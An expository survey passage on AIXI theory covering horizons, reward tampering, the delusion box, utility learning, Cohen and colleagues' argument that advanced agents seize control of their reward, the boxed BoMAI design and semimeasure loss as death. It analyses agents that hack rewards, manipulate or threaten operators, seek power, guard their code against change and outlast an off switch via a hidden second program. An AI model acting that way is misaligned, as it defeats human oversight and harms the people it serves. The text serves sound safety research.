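An agent with an infinite lifetime never reaches a point at which it should stop working, because after s days of work, one more day adds 2s + 1 days to the holiday. Hutter considers an agent that, in each cycle, takes an action that remains best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. Here that action is always to work, so the agent receives no reward, the worst possible result. With any finite lifetime, it would eventually have taken its holiday.

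This agent makes the mistake even though it knows its environment perfectly. An agent that had to learn the rules would discover them after some experimentation, and Hutter expects it would then make the same mistake. Maximising the average reward per cycle does not solve the problem. Over an infinite life, even the first billion cycles have no effect on the average, so the agent has no reason to behave well in them. Discounting future rewards does help. With γ = 0.95, the best plan is to work for 5 cycles, take 25 off and repeat.

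Average and discounted rewards are nevertheless closely related. In 2006 Hutter compared the average reward over longer and longer lifetimes with the discounted value of future rewards as the agent ages, with the remaining weights rescaled to add up to one. If both converge, their limits are equal, in any environment and for any discount whose weights never increase and have a finite sum. But one limit can exist without the other. Suppose the rewards alternate between runs of ones and runs of zeros, and each run is one cycle longer than the last. The average approaches 1/2. Under geometric discounting, the value keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's horizon. Under the quadratic discount, the horizon grows faster than the runs, so the value also approaches 1/2.

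For some tasks, the choice of horizon hardly matters. If the agent plays a series of games with known rules, and its moves in one game don't affect the next, any horizon longer than a game leads to the same moves. A long horizon has another drawback for an agent that is still learning. Hutter noted in 2000 that ξ had been proved a good approximation to μ only over stretches much shorter than the agent's past, and a plan for a whole lifetime extends far beyond that. He suspected that errors about the distant future would act like random disturbances with little influence on the present action. In his 2003 exposition, he was still unsure whether the horizon would be a central problem or a minor one, as long as it is very long and simple to describe, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles.

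## Control of the reward signal, and utilities other than reward

If AIXI can set its own reward, it will do so whenever the expected total is higher. Suppose the robot that tidies a kitchen has 10,000 cycles left, and the person enters a 1 in four cycles out of five. If the robot keeps tidying, its expected total is 8,000. It could instead spend 100 cycles getting hold of the keypad. If it succeeds, it enters a 1 in every remaining cycle, for a total of 9,900. If it fails, the person switches it off and it receives nothing more.

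The attempt is better than tidying if its chance of success exceeds 8,000/9,900, or about 81%. With 1,000 cycles left, the robot would need a chance of 89%, and with 500 or fewer, the attempt is not worth making even if success is certain. A longer horizon makes the keypad more attractive because the loss from taking it occurs only once, while the benefit recurs.

### Hutter's reply

Hutter's 2003 exposition warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent could obtain more reward by manipulating or threatening the people who teach it. He considers this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, since any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate them. Where there are no people to manipulate, for instance where the rewards serve a survival function, he writes that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". But he thinks such hacking is unlikely to help the agent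 survive in the long term, and that AIXI "will probably resist" it, as most people resist hard drugs.

The reply is correct for tampering that damages the agent. If taking the keypad gave the robot a reward of 1 in every cycle but wrecked it after 1,000 cycles, its total reward would be 1,000, compared with 8,000 for honest work. AIXI doesn't value survival in itself, but a broken robot collects no rewards.

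Even here the answer depends on the discount. An agent with geometric discounting and γ = 0.95 values a constant reward of 0.8 per cycle at 16 and a reward of 1 per cycle for only 50 cycles at about 18.5, so it takes the drug.

The drug analogy also assumes that tampering always causes damage. An agent that can foresee the damage can look for a way of tampering that avoids it, such as taking the keypad while continuing to charge its battery. A long horizon gives the agent a reason to refuse the harmful method, but also a reason to adopt the safe one.

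Honest work is also risky. Suppose the person will move out after 5,000 cycles, ending the rewards. Tidying is then worth only 4,000, and a 41% chance of securing the keypad is enough to justify the attempt. People who supply rewards can also lose interest, change their standards or switch the agent off, and controlling the signal protects the agent's rewards against all of these.

Hutter later took a less reassuring view. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) write that AIXI "would eventually seek arbitrary power in the world" so that it could intervene in its own reward. They argue that this follows directly from the instruction to maximise reward, and a follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), repeats the claim. The incentive does follow, but "eventually" goes further than the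 theory of AIXI supports. If the shortest programs on the reference machine make the keypad a trap, the agent may never touch it, just as it may never press the right button in the earlier two-button example.

### The delusion box

The best-known analysis of the problem dates from 2011. (The online entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had previously argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.) Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divide the environment into an inner environment and a device they call the delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation, here including any reward, and the box transforms it before it reaches the agent:

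$$o_t = d(a_t,\,o^e_t).$$

The agent writes the code for d. Each of its actions contains a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any means by which an agent could alter its own inputs, such as taping a picture over a camera or installing new software in a sensor.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they value and which future cycles they count.

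| Agent | What brings it utility | Cycles it counts | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | the reward received, at most 1 per cycle | the next m, equally | yes |
| Goal-seeking | observations that meet a fixed goal, once | all, with half the weight for each cycle of delay | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | a correct prediction of its next input | the next m, equally | yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | a history to which its prior gave a low probability | only the one m cycles ahead | not consistently |

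The reinforcement learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, can program the box to show a reward of 1 in every cycle. Let p be its credence that a box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects per cycle if there is a box that it does not use. Using the box is worth at least p per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most p r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

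$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With r̄ = 0.8, the threshold is 5/6. These bounds favour honest work because they assume that trying to program a box that doesn't exist yields no reward. If honest work yields 0.8 whether or not the box exists, a credence above 0.8 that it exists is enough to make trying to program it the better choice.

The goal-seeking agent forges the observations that count as success. Because it prefers to succeed sooner, it may do this even when its credence p is small. If forging the evidence takes one cycle and reaching the goal takes eleven, it uses the box once p exceeds $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. Replacing the reward with a goal therefore leaves the agent with the same incentive if the goal is defined by observations alone.

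The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show something easy to predict. It only has to learn that a box exists, and it makes fewer mistakes learning this than it would learning how the complicated inner environment works.

The knowledge-seeking agent has little reason to use the box, because it can predict the output of code that it wrote itself, and a percept that it can predict with certainty eliminates no programs. The inner environment is a better source of surprises. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that this argument holds if the box cannot produce random observations with equal probabilities. A box that used coin flips to generate observations could produce improbable histories indefinitely.

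Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, but such an agent would do a useful task, such as tidying a kitchen, only if it learned something from it. They call their results statements and arguments, not theorems, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs. The argument about the reinforcement learner is nearly a complete proof, however, provided that the agent has come to believe that the delusion box exists.

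### From delusion to survival

Ring and Orseau point out that the comparison with drugs fails in one respect. A drug user may lose the ability to think clearly, but the reinforcement learning agent can overwrite only the reward and still receive the rest of the observation unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they no longer see the real environment.

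The difference matters once the agent can die. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle where its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

In their main example, the reinforcement learner's code can be replaced only by that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The box shows a 1 as long as the original code runs. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility function. If both know their environment, they behave identically.

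Hutter expected concern for survival to keep AIXI from hacking its reward. In this example, the agent hacks its reward first and then has only its survival left to protect. The proof covers only a special case with two possible programs, but the reasoning applies wherever an agent can secure the maximum reward for as long as it keeps running. Once it has done so, its performance on the task no longer affects its total reward, but threats to its code or hardware still do.

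A goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because blinding itself makes it vulnerable. Ring and Orseau suggest that it may first look for a safe state in which to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. They also show that a survival agent stops exploring in some environments. If an action once led to the temporary deletion of the agent's code, the agent may never try that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

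### Dewey's two alternatives

In the same year, Daniel Dewey drew the more general conclusion that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise its expected rewards, and that no choice of rewards changes that goal. The designer can only try to arrange the world so that the agent has to do something useful to be rewarded. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises Dewey as claiming that such agents will alter their environments to get rewards, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted.

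Dewey's first alternative is to replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u that the designer writes down in advance. It assigns a number to each complete history $h_m$, the record of all actions and percepts up to cycle m. If h is the history so far, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_{h_m}\xi^\pi(h_m\mid h)\,u(h_m),$$

where $\xi^\pi(h_m\mid h)$ is the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that π leads from h to $h_m$. AIXI is the special case in which u adds up the rewards in the history.

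The new agent has no reason to take over a keypad, because the numbers that arrive from it have no special role. And since histories include actions, u can give a low value to any history in which the agent programs a delusion box. But the designer has to anticipate every form of tampering. If u penalises taping a picture over the camera but not moving the camera to face a picture, the agent will find the second method. The designer also has to express the agent's whole purpose as a function of camera images and motor commands, which rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

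The second alternative spares the designer some of that work. The agent begins with several candidate utility functions and a rule P(u | h), which gives the probability that u is the right one in light of a history. It maximises

$$\sum_{h_m}\xi^\pi(h_m\mid h)\sum_u P(u\mid h_m)\,u(h_m).$$

*Value learners & wireheading*, a critique of this proposal, illustrates it with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can find out which. A correct delivery adds 1 to utility, flying to the home subtracts 0.1, and flying to the workplace subtracts 0.4. If the drone guesses, it does best to fly to the home, with an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it first asks a neutral question and gets a true answer, the flight subtracts 0.25 on average, so the expected utility is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The drone has a reason to ask because the formula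 evaluates each future by the utility function that the evidence in that future supports.

However, the same reason can lead the drone to tamper with the answer. Suppose it can ask a leading question to which the customer always replies "home", and the rule P treats every reply as conclusive. The drone then expects a utility of 0.9 from asking the leading question, so it asks and delivers half its sandwiches to an empty house. Armstrong calls this kind of manipulation motivated value selection, in a 2015 paper of the same name.

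A suitable rule removes the incentive. It has to treat the reply to the leading question as no evidence at all, which brings the value of asking it back down to 0.4. More generally, the expected future probability of each utility function has to equal its present probability under every policy:

$$\sum_{h_m}\xi^\pi(h_m\mid h)\,P(u\mid h_m)=P(u\mid h).$$

The agent can then expect to become better informed about its values, but it cannot push the answer in its preferred direction. Armstrong says the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, but cautions that this may be too restrictive, because nobody yet knows of general agents with the required features.

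*Value learners & wireheading* makes a further criticism. For any complete history, the inner sum in Dewey's second formula is a single number,

$$\bar u(h_m)=\sum_u P(u\mid h_m)\,u(h_m),$$

so an agent that learns its utility function is formally an agent with a fixed utility function over histories. Everything that the designer needed to get right in u now has to be right in P. The gain is one of convenience, and a considerable one, since it may be easier to say what counts as evidence about a customer's wishes than to list the wishes. The essay also warns that the good properties may not survive approximation. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead, for example, can have a reason to prevent its later self from looking beyond the same date.

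Reward can serve as evidence about the true utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that this function is unknown to the agent and assigns an inner reward to each state of the environment. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a state-dependent "self-delusion function" may have distorted. An agent that rewires its sensor to report 1 enters a state where this function turns every inner reward into 1. The observed reward is then 1 under every candidate utility function, so it gives no evidence about which candidate is true, and the agent has no use for it. But to reason this way, the agent must know which states distort the reward, so it needs a description of the world behind its percepts.

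### Goals and the insides of programs

AIXI's hypotheses have no common format for such a description. The consistent programs share only the fact that they turned the same actions into the same percepts. One may simulate a house with objects in rooms, another the positions of atoms, and a third may contain only a long list of pixels. Suppose the first program uses cell 17 of its work tape to record whether the kitchen is clean. A utility function that reads cell 17 gives the right answer for that program. In the second program, the same cell holds a digit of some atom's position, and the third program has no representation of a kitchen.

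A goal can be stated for all the programs at once only in terms of actions and percepts. Putting a reward inside each percept does this, but the goal then refers to the agent's inputs. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes the opposite mistake as a type error. A program's output is not an event in the real world, so one cannot simply say that such an event caused it.

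Hibbard's solution in *Model-based Utility Functions* has two steps. The agent first infers a model λ of its environment from its history. Its utility function then refers to the sequence z of the model's internal states, and the agent averages over the sequences that are compatible with what it has seen:

$$u(h')=\sum_z P(z\mid h',\lambda)\,u_\lambda(h',z).$$

Suppose the model λ includes a kitchen, a camera and some tape. If the robot imagines taping a picture of a clean kitchen over the lens, the predicted percepts show a clean kitchen, but the kitchen in the model is still dirty, so the utility is low. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard compares this to how people judge such temptations by what they care about now, such as their health and relationships.

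One objection is that the model may be wrong. Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. This is a fair answer about accuracy, but a model can predict every percept correctly and still have no variable that corresponds to a clean kitchen, or have one that nobody knows how to find. The designer also has to write $u_\lambda$, or a rule that produces it, before the agent has learned λ.

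Alex Mennen's variant of AIXI keeps all the programs. In the original formula, the sum of rewards is the same for every program that outputs a given series of percepts, so one can move it inside the sum over programs without changing anything. Mennen then replaces it with a utility that depends on the program:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q,\,a_{1:m}).$$

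Here u(q, a₁:ₘ) is the utility of everything that happens when the program q runs with those actions, whether or not the agent sees it. Suppose two programs of 20 and 23 bits both output images of a clean kitchen. In the first the kitchen is clean, and in the second a picture covers the lens. If u is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the expected utility given these images is 8/9. If the robot had put the picture there, programs of the second kind would have nearly all the weight, and the expected utility given the same images would be close to 0.

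With an infinite lifetime, such an agent may keep postponing a payoff that grows with delay and never collect it. Mennen rules this out by requiring two plans to have close utilities whenever they agree for long enough.

The formula removes the special status of percepts, but it needs a function u that can examine any program whatsoever and recognise a clean kitchen in it. One could also average u over the consistent programs, by weight, and obtain an ordinary utility function over histories, so Mennen's agent is another case of Dewey's first alternative. It shows more clearly what a designer would have to specify. Neither Mennen nor Hibbard explains how to write such a function for an arbitrary program, and an error in it would give the agent something new to exploit. (Wyeth and Hutter have since developed a general theory of utilities for AIXI, which the next section takes up.)

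### Whether the reward or its meaning is the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a reinforcement learner cannot work out what its rewards are for. When people send a high reward because something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

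The main example is a box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well: the reward is the number on the box (the distal hypothesis), or it is the number the camera reads (the proximal hypothesis). The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the setup is as described, the agent receives a reward of 1, which rules out every program that implements the distal hypothesis, because those programs predicted a different reward.

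AIXI's exploration rule roughly indicates when the test is worthwhile. Suppose honest work brings 0.8 per cycle, and the distal program is five bits shorter than the proximal one, so 32 times as probable. If the distal program is true, the test wastes one cycle and loses 0.8. If the proximal program is true, the agent gains 0.2 in this cycle and every later one. Testing is better than never testing if the agent has more than 128 cycles left.

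The argument for advanced agents in general rests on six assumptions, which Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large initial bias against the proximal hypothesis.
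4. A test that separates the two hypotheses is possible and costs little according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the proximal hypothesis and accepts it. Under the last two, it can then take control of its reward, even against people who try to stop it. After that its reward is at the maximum, so it can raise its expected total only by making the loss of the signal less likely. In an article in The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that the agent would outcompete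 people for energy and leave none for growing food.

AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by definition, because it considers every program and plans optimally by its own beliefs. Whether the third holds depends on program lengths, and so on the reference machine. Cohen concedes that it may fail for an agent that has only played chess. The hypothesis "reward comes from winning" is much shorter than a description of the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and the memory cell that records the result. An agent that works in the physical world has to model the Earth and the computer anyway, so the proximal hypothesis takes few extra bits to describe.

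The most debated objection is that an agent trained with rewards need not want rewards. A comment on the essay describes a hypothetical monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change what the monk cares about. Similarly, an agent could form the hypothesis about reward without adopting reward as a goal. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that gets 50 tries at each of many unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must find out what produces reward and then pursue it, and it could use that ability elsewhere. Cohen also argues that people have innate drives that did not come from reward, so their restraint is weak evidence about pure reinforcement learners. The video game example shows that such an agent can seek reward when a task requires it, but not that it would do so everywhere. The dispute does not affect AIXI,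 because its definition makes the sum of rewards its goal.

Several designs try to break one of the other assumptions. Agents that imitate people or stay close to what people would do may violate the second, though Cohen fears that this would limit their abilities. Myopic agents, which care only about the near future, violate the fourth, because even a brief test uses up much of the time they care about. An off switch breaks none of the assumptions, because the agent could start a second program, before anyone grows suspicious, that keeps protecting the signal after the agent is off.

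*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when agents have an incentive to tamper with their reward. One agent in the paper evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function, so it has no reason to rewrite that function. It may still tamper with the observations that function takes as input. Cohen objects that the paper's remedy for input tampering requires a known environment, and AIXI is designed for unknown ones.

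Using estimates that lean toward optimism, Cohen's essay also calculates a chance of at least 39% that dangerously advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. This figure depends on the six assumptions and on guesses about future laws and developers, and the mathematics of AIXI does not support those guesses.

### A sealed room and short episodes

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's 2020 paper presents Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent meant to have no use for power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it prints text on a screen and a human operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Its interaction with the operator is divided into episodes with a fixed number of steps, and it maximises only the current episode's reward. The operator can leave the room only by first pressing a button that ends the episode and sets the reward for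 its remaining steps to 0.

Suppose BoMAI persuades the operator to seize a power station for it. That episode's rewards are final by the time the operator reaches the door, so seizing the station cannot raise them. AIXI has a long horizon, so it would count the rewards that the station could protect for years afterwards.

BoMAI explores only by letting a human mentor choose all the actions in some episodes. The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is proportional to the information that the agent expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so this probability shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, if its initial hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

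The harder part is to make the agent believe that outside events don't affect its reward. BoMAI plans with the single most probable model of its environment. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, a model in which the reward is what the operator typed fits the agent's experience as well as one in which the reward is what a certain memory cell contains. Someone might alter that cell after the operator has left, so an agent with the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes it.

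Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. Their Turing machines have a work tape of limited length s for calculations during an episode and an unlimited one for calculations between episodes. A model's weight is proportional to $\beta^s$, with β between 0 and 1, so each extra cell on the limited tape makes the model less probable. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more of these cells than one that doesn't update that world until the episode is over. Ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of 1,024 if β = 1/2, and by a factor of $10^{20}$ if β = 1/100.

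They call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. Their theorem states that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory than the true model. As evidence, they surveyed successful agents on a public leaderboard and found that memory use increased with the size of the agents' environments. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test the assumption for a room and the world outside it.

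The theorem also covers only the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Inside the room, BoMAI still seeks high rewards and can get them by being convincing instead of correct. The paper suggests that a team of operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal, and become better judges over time. A more serious concern is that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. That reply depends on the operator noticing what BoMAI is trying to get done, and they acknowledge that an operator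 may serve as its agent "unknowingly".

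## Programs that stop producing percepts

Some of the programs that reproduce AIXI's history will never output another percept. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and output its next percept only when it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program will search forever. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) lists what can happen after a universal machine has printed a given string: it may halt, run forever without printing anything else, or print more.

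The agent cannot leave out the silent programs, because an algorithm that identified them all would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Restricting the hypotheses to computable environments whose probabilities add up to one doesn't help either. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that no computable probability distribution gives some weight to every computable one. If one did, a program could compute a sequence that always contradicts the distribution's predictions, so the distribution would fail on a sequence it was supposed to learn. Hutter's larger class, which includes environments that may stop, has a universal mixture that a program can approximate from below.

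The price is that the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than one. The shortfall, called the semimeasure loss, is

$$L_\xi(h\,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h\,a),$$

where h is the history and a is the next action. (A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that allows such a shortfall.) Suppose that program P4 on the toy machine falls silent after cycle 1 instead of giving a reward of 0. After taking s and receiving 1/2, the agent expects t to bring a reward of 1 with probability 2/7 and a reward of 0 with probability 4/7. The missing 1/7 belongs to P4. If any percept arrives, P4 drops out, as it would if it had output the wrong one.

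On a universal machine, the probabilities of the next symbol add up to less than one after every history. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that this shortfall shrinks to zero along any computable sequence. Each program can stop for good at only one point in the sequence, so the weights of all the programs that stop somewhere along it add up to at most one. The decline is slightly uneven, because a program that stops after a round number of symbols is shorter, and so has more weight, than one that stops after a typical number nearby.

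### Rewards earned before the end

The missing probability also exposes a flaw in the one-line formula for AIXI. The formula counts only programs that output percepts all the way to cycle m, so if a program stops earlier, the formula leaves out the rewards it gave before stopping. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction. The other gives a tiny reward ε, and the interaction continues forever with no further reward. An agent that follows the one-line formula and looks at least two cycles ahead chooses ε.

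The step-by-step calculation, which works backward from the last cycle, avoids this because it weights each reward by the probability of receiving it. Both methods give the same result when no probability is missing. Leike and Hutter recommend the step-by-step version, usually called the recursive value function, and the rest of this section uses it.

### The missing probability as a chance of death

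*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in the current cycle. If no percept arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and never acts again.

One could also describe death as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept in every cycle. Martin and colleagues prove that the two descriptions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward if the reward in the death state is 0. They add a death percept to the environment, give it exactly the missing probability, and let it repeat forever. Every policy keeps its value because the added percepts bring no reward. In the toy machine, the values of s and t are the same whether P4 gives rewards of 0 from cycle 2 on or stops producing percepts, so the agent makes the same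 choices.

The agent therefore treats death as worth 0, although its definition never states that value. As a result, adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent does. Suppose a robot knows its environment has ten cycles left and expects a reward of 0.8 in each. It can also take an action after which no percept will ever arrive. Continuing is worth 8 and ending is worth 0, so it continues. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −2 and ending is still worth 0, so the robot ends the interaction. In an environment that always produces percepts, the subtraction would not change the robot's choice. A death state with an explicit reward of 0 would drop to −1 per cycle, or −10 in total, so the robot would still continue.

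Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, avoids any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever one is available.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" tentatively suggests using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became able to, and the designer would not have to specify in advance which behaviour is dangerous. The paper concedes that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant challenge. AIXI also might not expect its percepts to stop when its hardware is destroyed. It could just as well predict an endless series of blank percepts, each with a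 reward of −1, and it would then resist destruction if its present rewards were any higher than that.

### What survival teaches the agent

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, but the only experience that would favour a high risk is death itself, which it can't learn from. Let μ be an environment in which the agent may die, and let μ_norm be its safe counterpart, which has the same relative probabilities for the percepts but no missing probability. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent's belief in μ relative to μ_norm never rises, because each time the agent survives a cycle, the ratio of its belief in μ to its belief in μ_norm is multiplied by the chance of survival under μ.

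Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 in every cycle, and the agent starts out considering this environment 100 times as probable as a safe version. Surviving 50 cycles multiplies that ratio by $0.9^{50}$, or about 1/194, so the agent now considers the safe version nearly twice as probable. If these are the only two hypotheses, it estimates its risk of dying in the next cycle at about 3.4%, although the true risk is still 10%. Only about one agent in 200 survives 50 cycles, but all that do underestimate the risk in this way.

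In any computable environment μ, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero in the long run, even if the environment is dangerous. If the true risk is a constant 10% per step, no agent survives forever, so the result applies only to the shrinking share of agents still alive. The more danger AIXI has survived, the more its behaviour can differ from that of AIμ, which knows the true risk.

AIXI's estimate of its probability of death falls only for the actions it takes. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. When rewards are positive, AIXI never jumps. It becomes sure that it will survive as long as it keeps taking the safe action, but its history gives it no reason to doubt that the jump would be fatal.

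### Utilities for histories that break off

When a history ends early, its obvious value under the sum of rewards is the total received by then. The other goals discussed in the previous section don't always give such a history an obvious value. Wyeth and Hutter face this problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), where they replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function over histories. For example, suppose a history has utility 1 if the agent presses a button in cycle 100 and 0 otherwise. If a program stops in cycle 50, it isn't clear what utility that outcome should have.

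If stopping means death, the history is complete after 50 cycles, and the designer must assign a utility to that finite history. This case needs only ordinary probability theory, because Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over all finite and infinite histories. In that distribution, the probability that the history ends at a given point is the semimeasure loss there.

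They consider it just as natural to say that the program has only failed to predict what comes next. The missing probability then represents total ignorance and could belong to any continuation of the history. In one of their examples, a semimeasure over bits gives probability 1/4 to a first bit of 0 and 1/4 to a first bit of 1, leaving 1/2 unassigned. If that half can be split between the two bits in any way, the probability of a 0 lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The agent's beliefs are then a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (2026) also identifies a semimeasure with such a set.

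An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for combining them into one value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For utilities that are never negative it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db,$$

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to utilities of at least b. Suppose a bet on the first bit pays 10 for a 0 and 4 for a 1. A payment of at least 4 is certain whatever the bit is, and a payment of 10 has a guaranteed probability of 1/4. The integral is therefore 4 + 6 · 1/4 = 5.5. The worst distribution in the set puts the whole unassigned half on the bit 1, and its expected payment is also 3/4 · 4 + 1/4 · 10 = 5.5. This agreement is general for the semimeasures in question. The Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set allows, so an agent that maximises it prepares for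 the worst case. If the unassigned half meant death with a payment of 0, the bet would be worth only 3.5.

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted sum of rewards equals the recursive value function, because the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, which adds the same amount as no continuation. The two values can differ when the lowest reward is not 0. For the robot with rewards between −1 and 0, the Choquet integral counts ignorance about the remaining ten cycles as −10, so the robot continues. More generally, adding a constant to every reward raises the expected total by the same amount under every distribution in the set, so it does not change the agent's preferences.

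Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how much can depend on the interpretation. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends and no reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has the weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a chance of $2^{-t}$ of receiving the reward in cycle t, so the value is

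$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = 2\cdot\frac{1/4}{1-1/4}=\frac23.$$

Even taking action 2 once and then switching to action 1 is worth only 3/4, so the agent plays safe.

Under the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow a break is a reward of 1 in every cycle, because every reward in this environment is 1 or 2. Always taking action 2 thus brings at least 1 per cycle, which is worth 1 in total, plus an extra 1 in each cycle that the agent is sure to reach, which is worth 1/3. The sum is 4/3, enough to reverse the choice, though Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value exceeds 2/3. A third possibility is to normalise by rescaling the probabilities in each cycle so that they add up to one. This removes the risk from the calculation, and action 2 yields 2.

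| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards would bring the middle figure for action 2 back to 2/3, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0.

### Optimal policies and approximation from below

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. For example, if the reward described earlier, which grows slightly with each cycle of delay, is not discounted, the agent can always do better by waiting one more cycle. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases much as Mennen did, by requiring that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. An optimal policy exists for any utility function that is continuous in this sense.

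The worst-case rule also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function and the environment's probabilities from below, it can do the same for the Choquet value of the best policy. As the program finds more of the possible continuations, it replaces worst-case assumptions with actual outcomes, so its estimate can only rise. The death reading lacks this guarantee because the chance that a history ends at a given point is the difference between two numbers whose estimates both rise during the calculation, so the estimate of that chance can fall as well as rise. If rewards can be negative, a program generally cannot approximate the standard value function from below. However, the worst-case rule's advantage does not by itself improve the best known result on approximating AIXI.

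The death reading is formally more general than the worst-case reading. An agent that follows the worst-case rule behaves exactly like one that believes it can die and assigns each broken-off history the utility of its worst continuation, but the death reading also allows other utilities.

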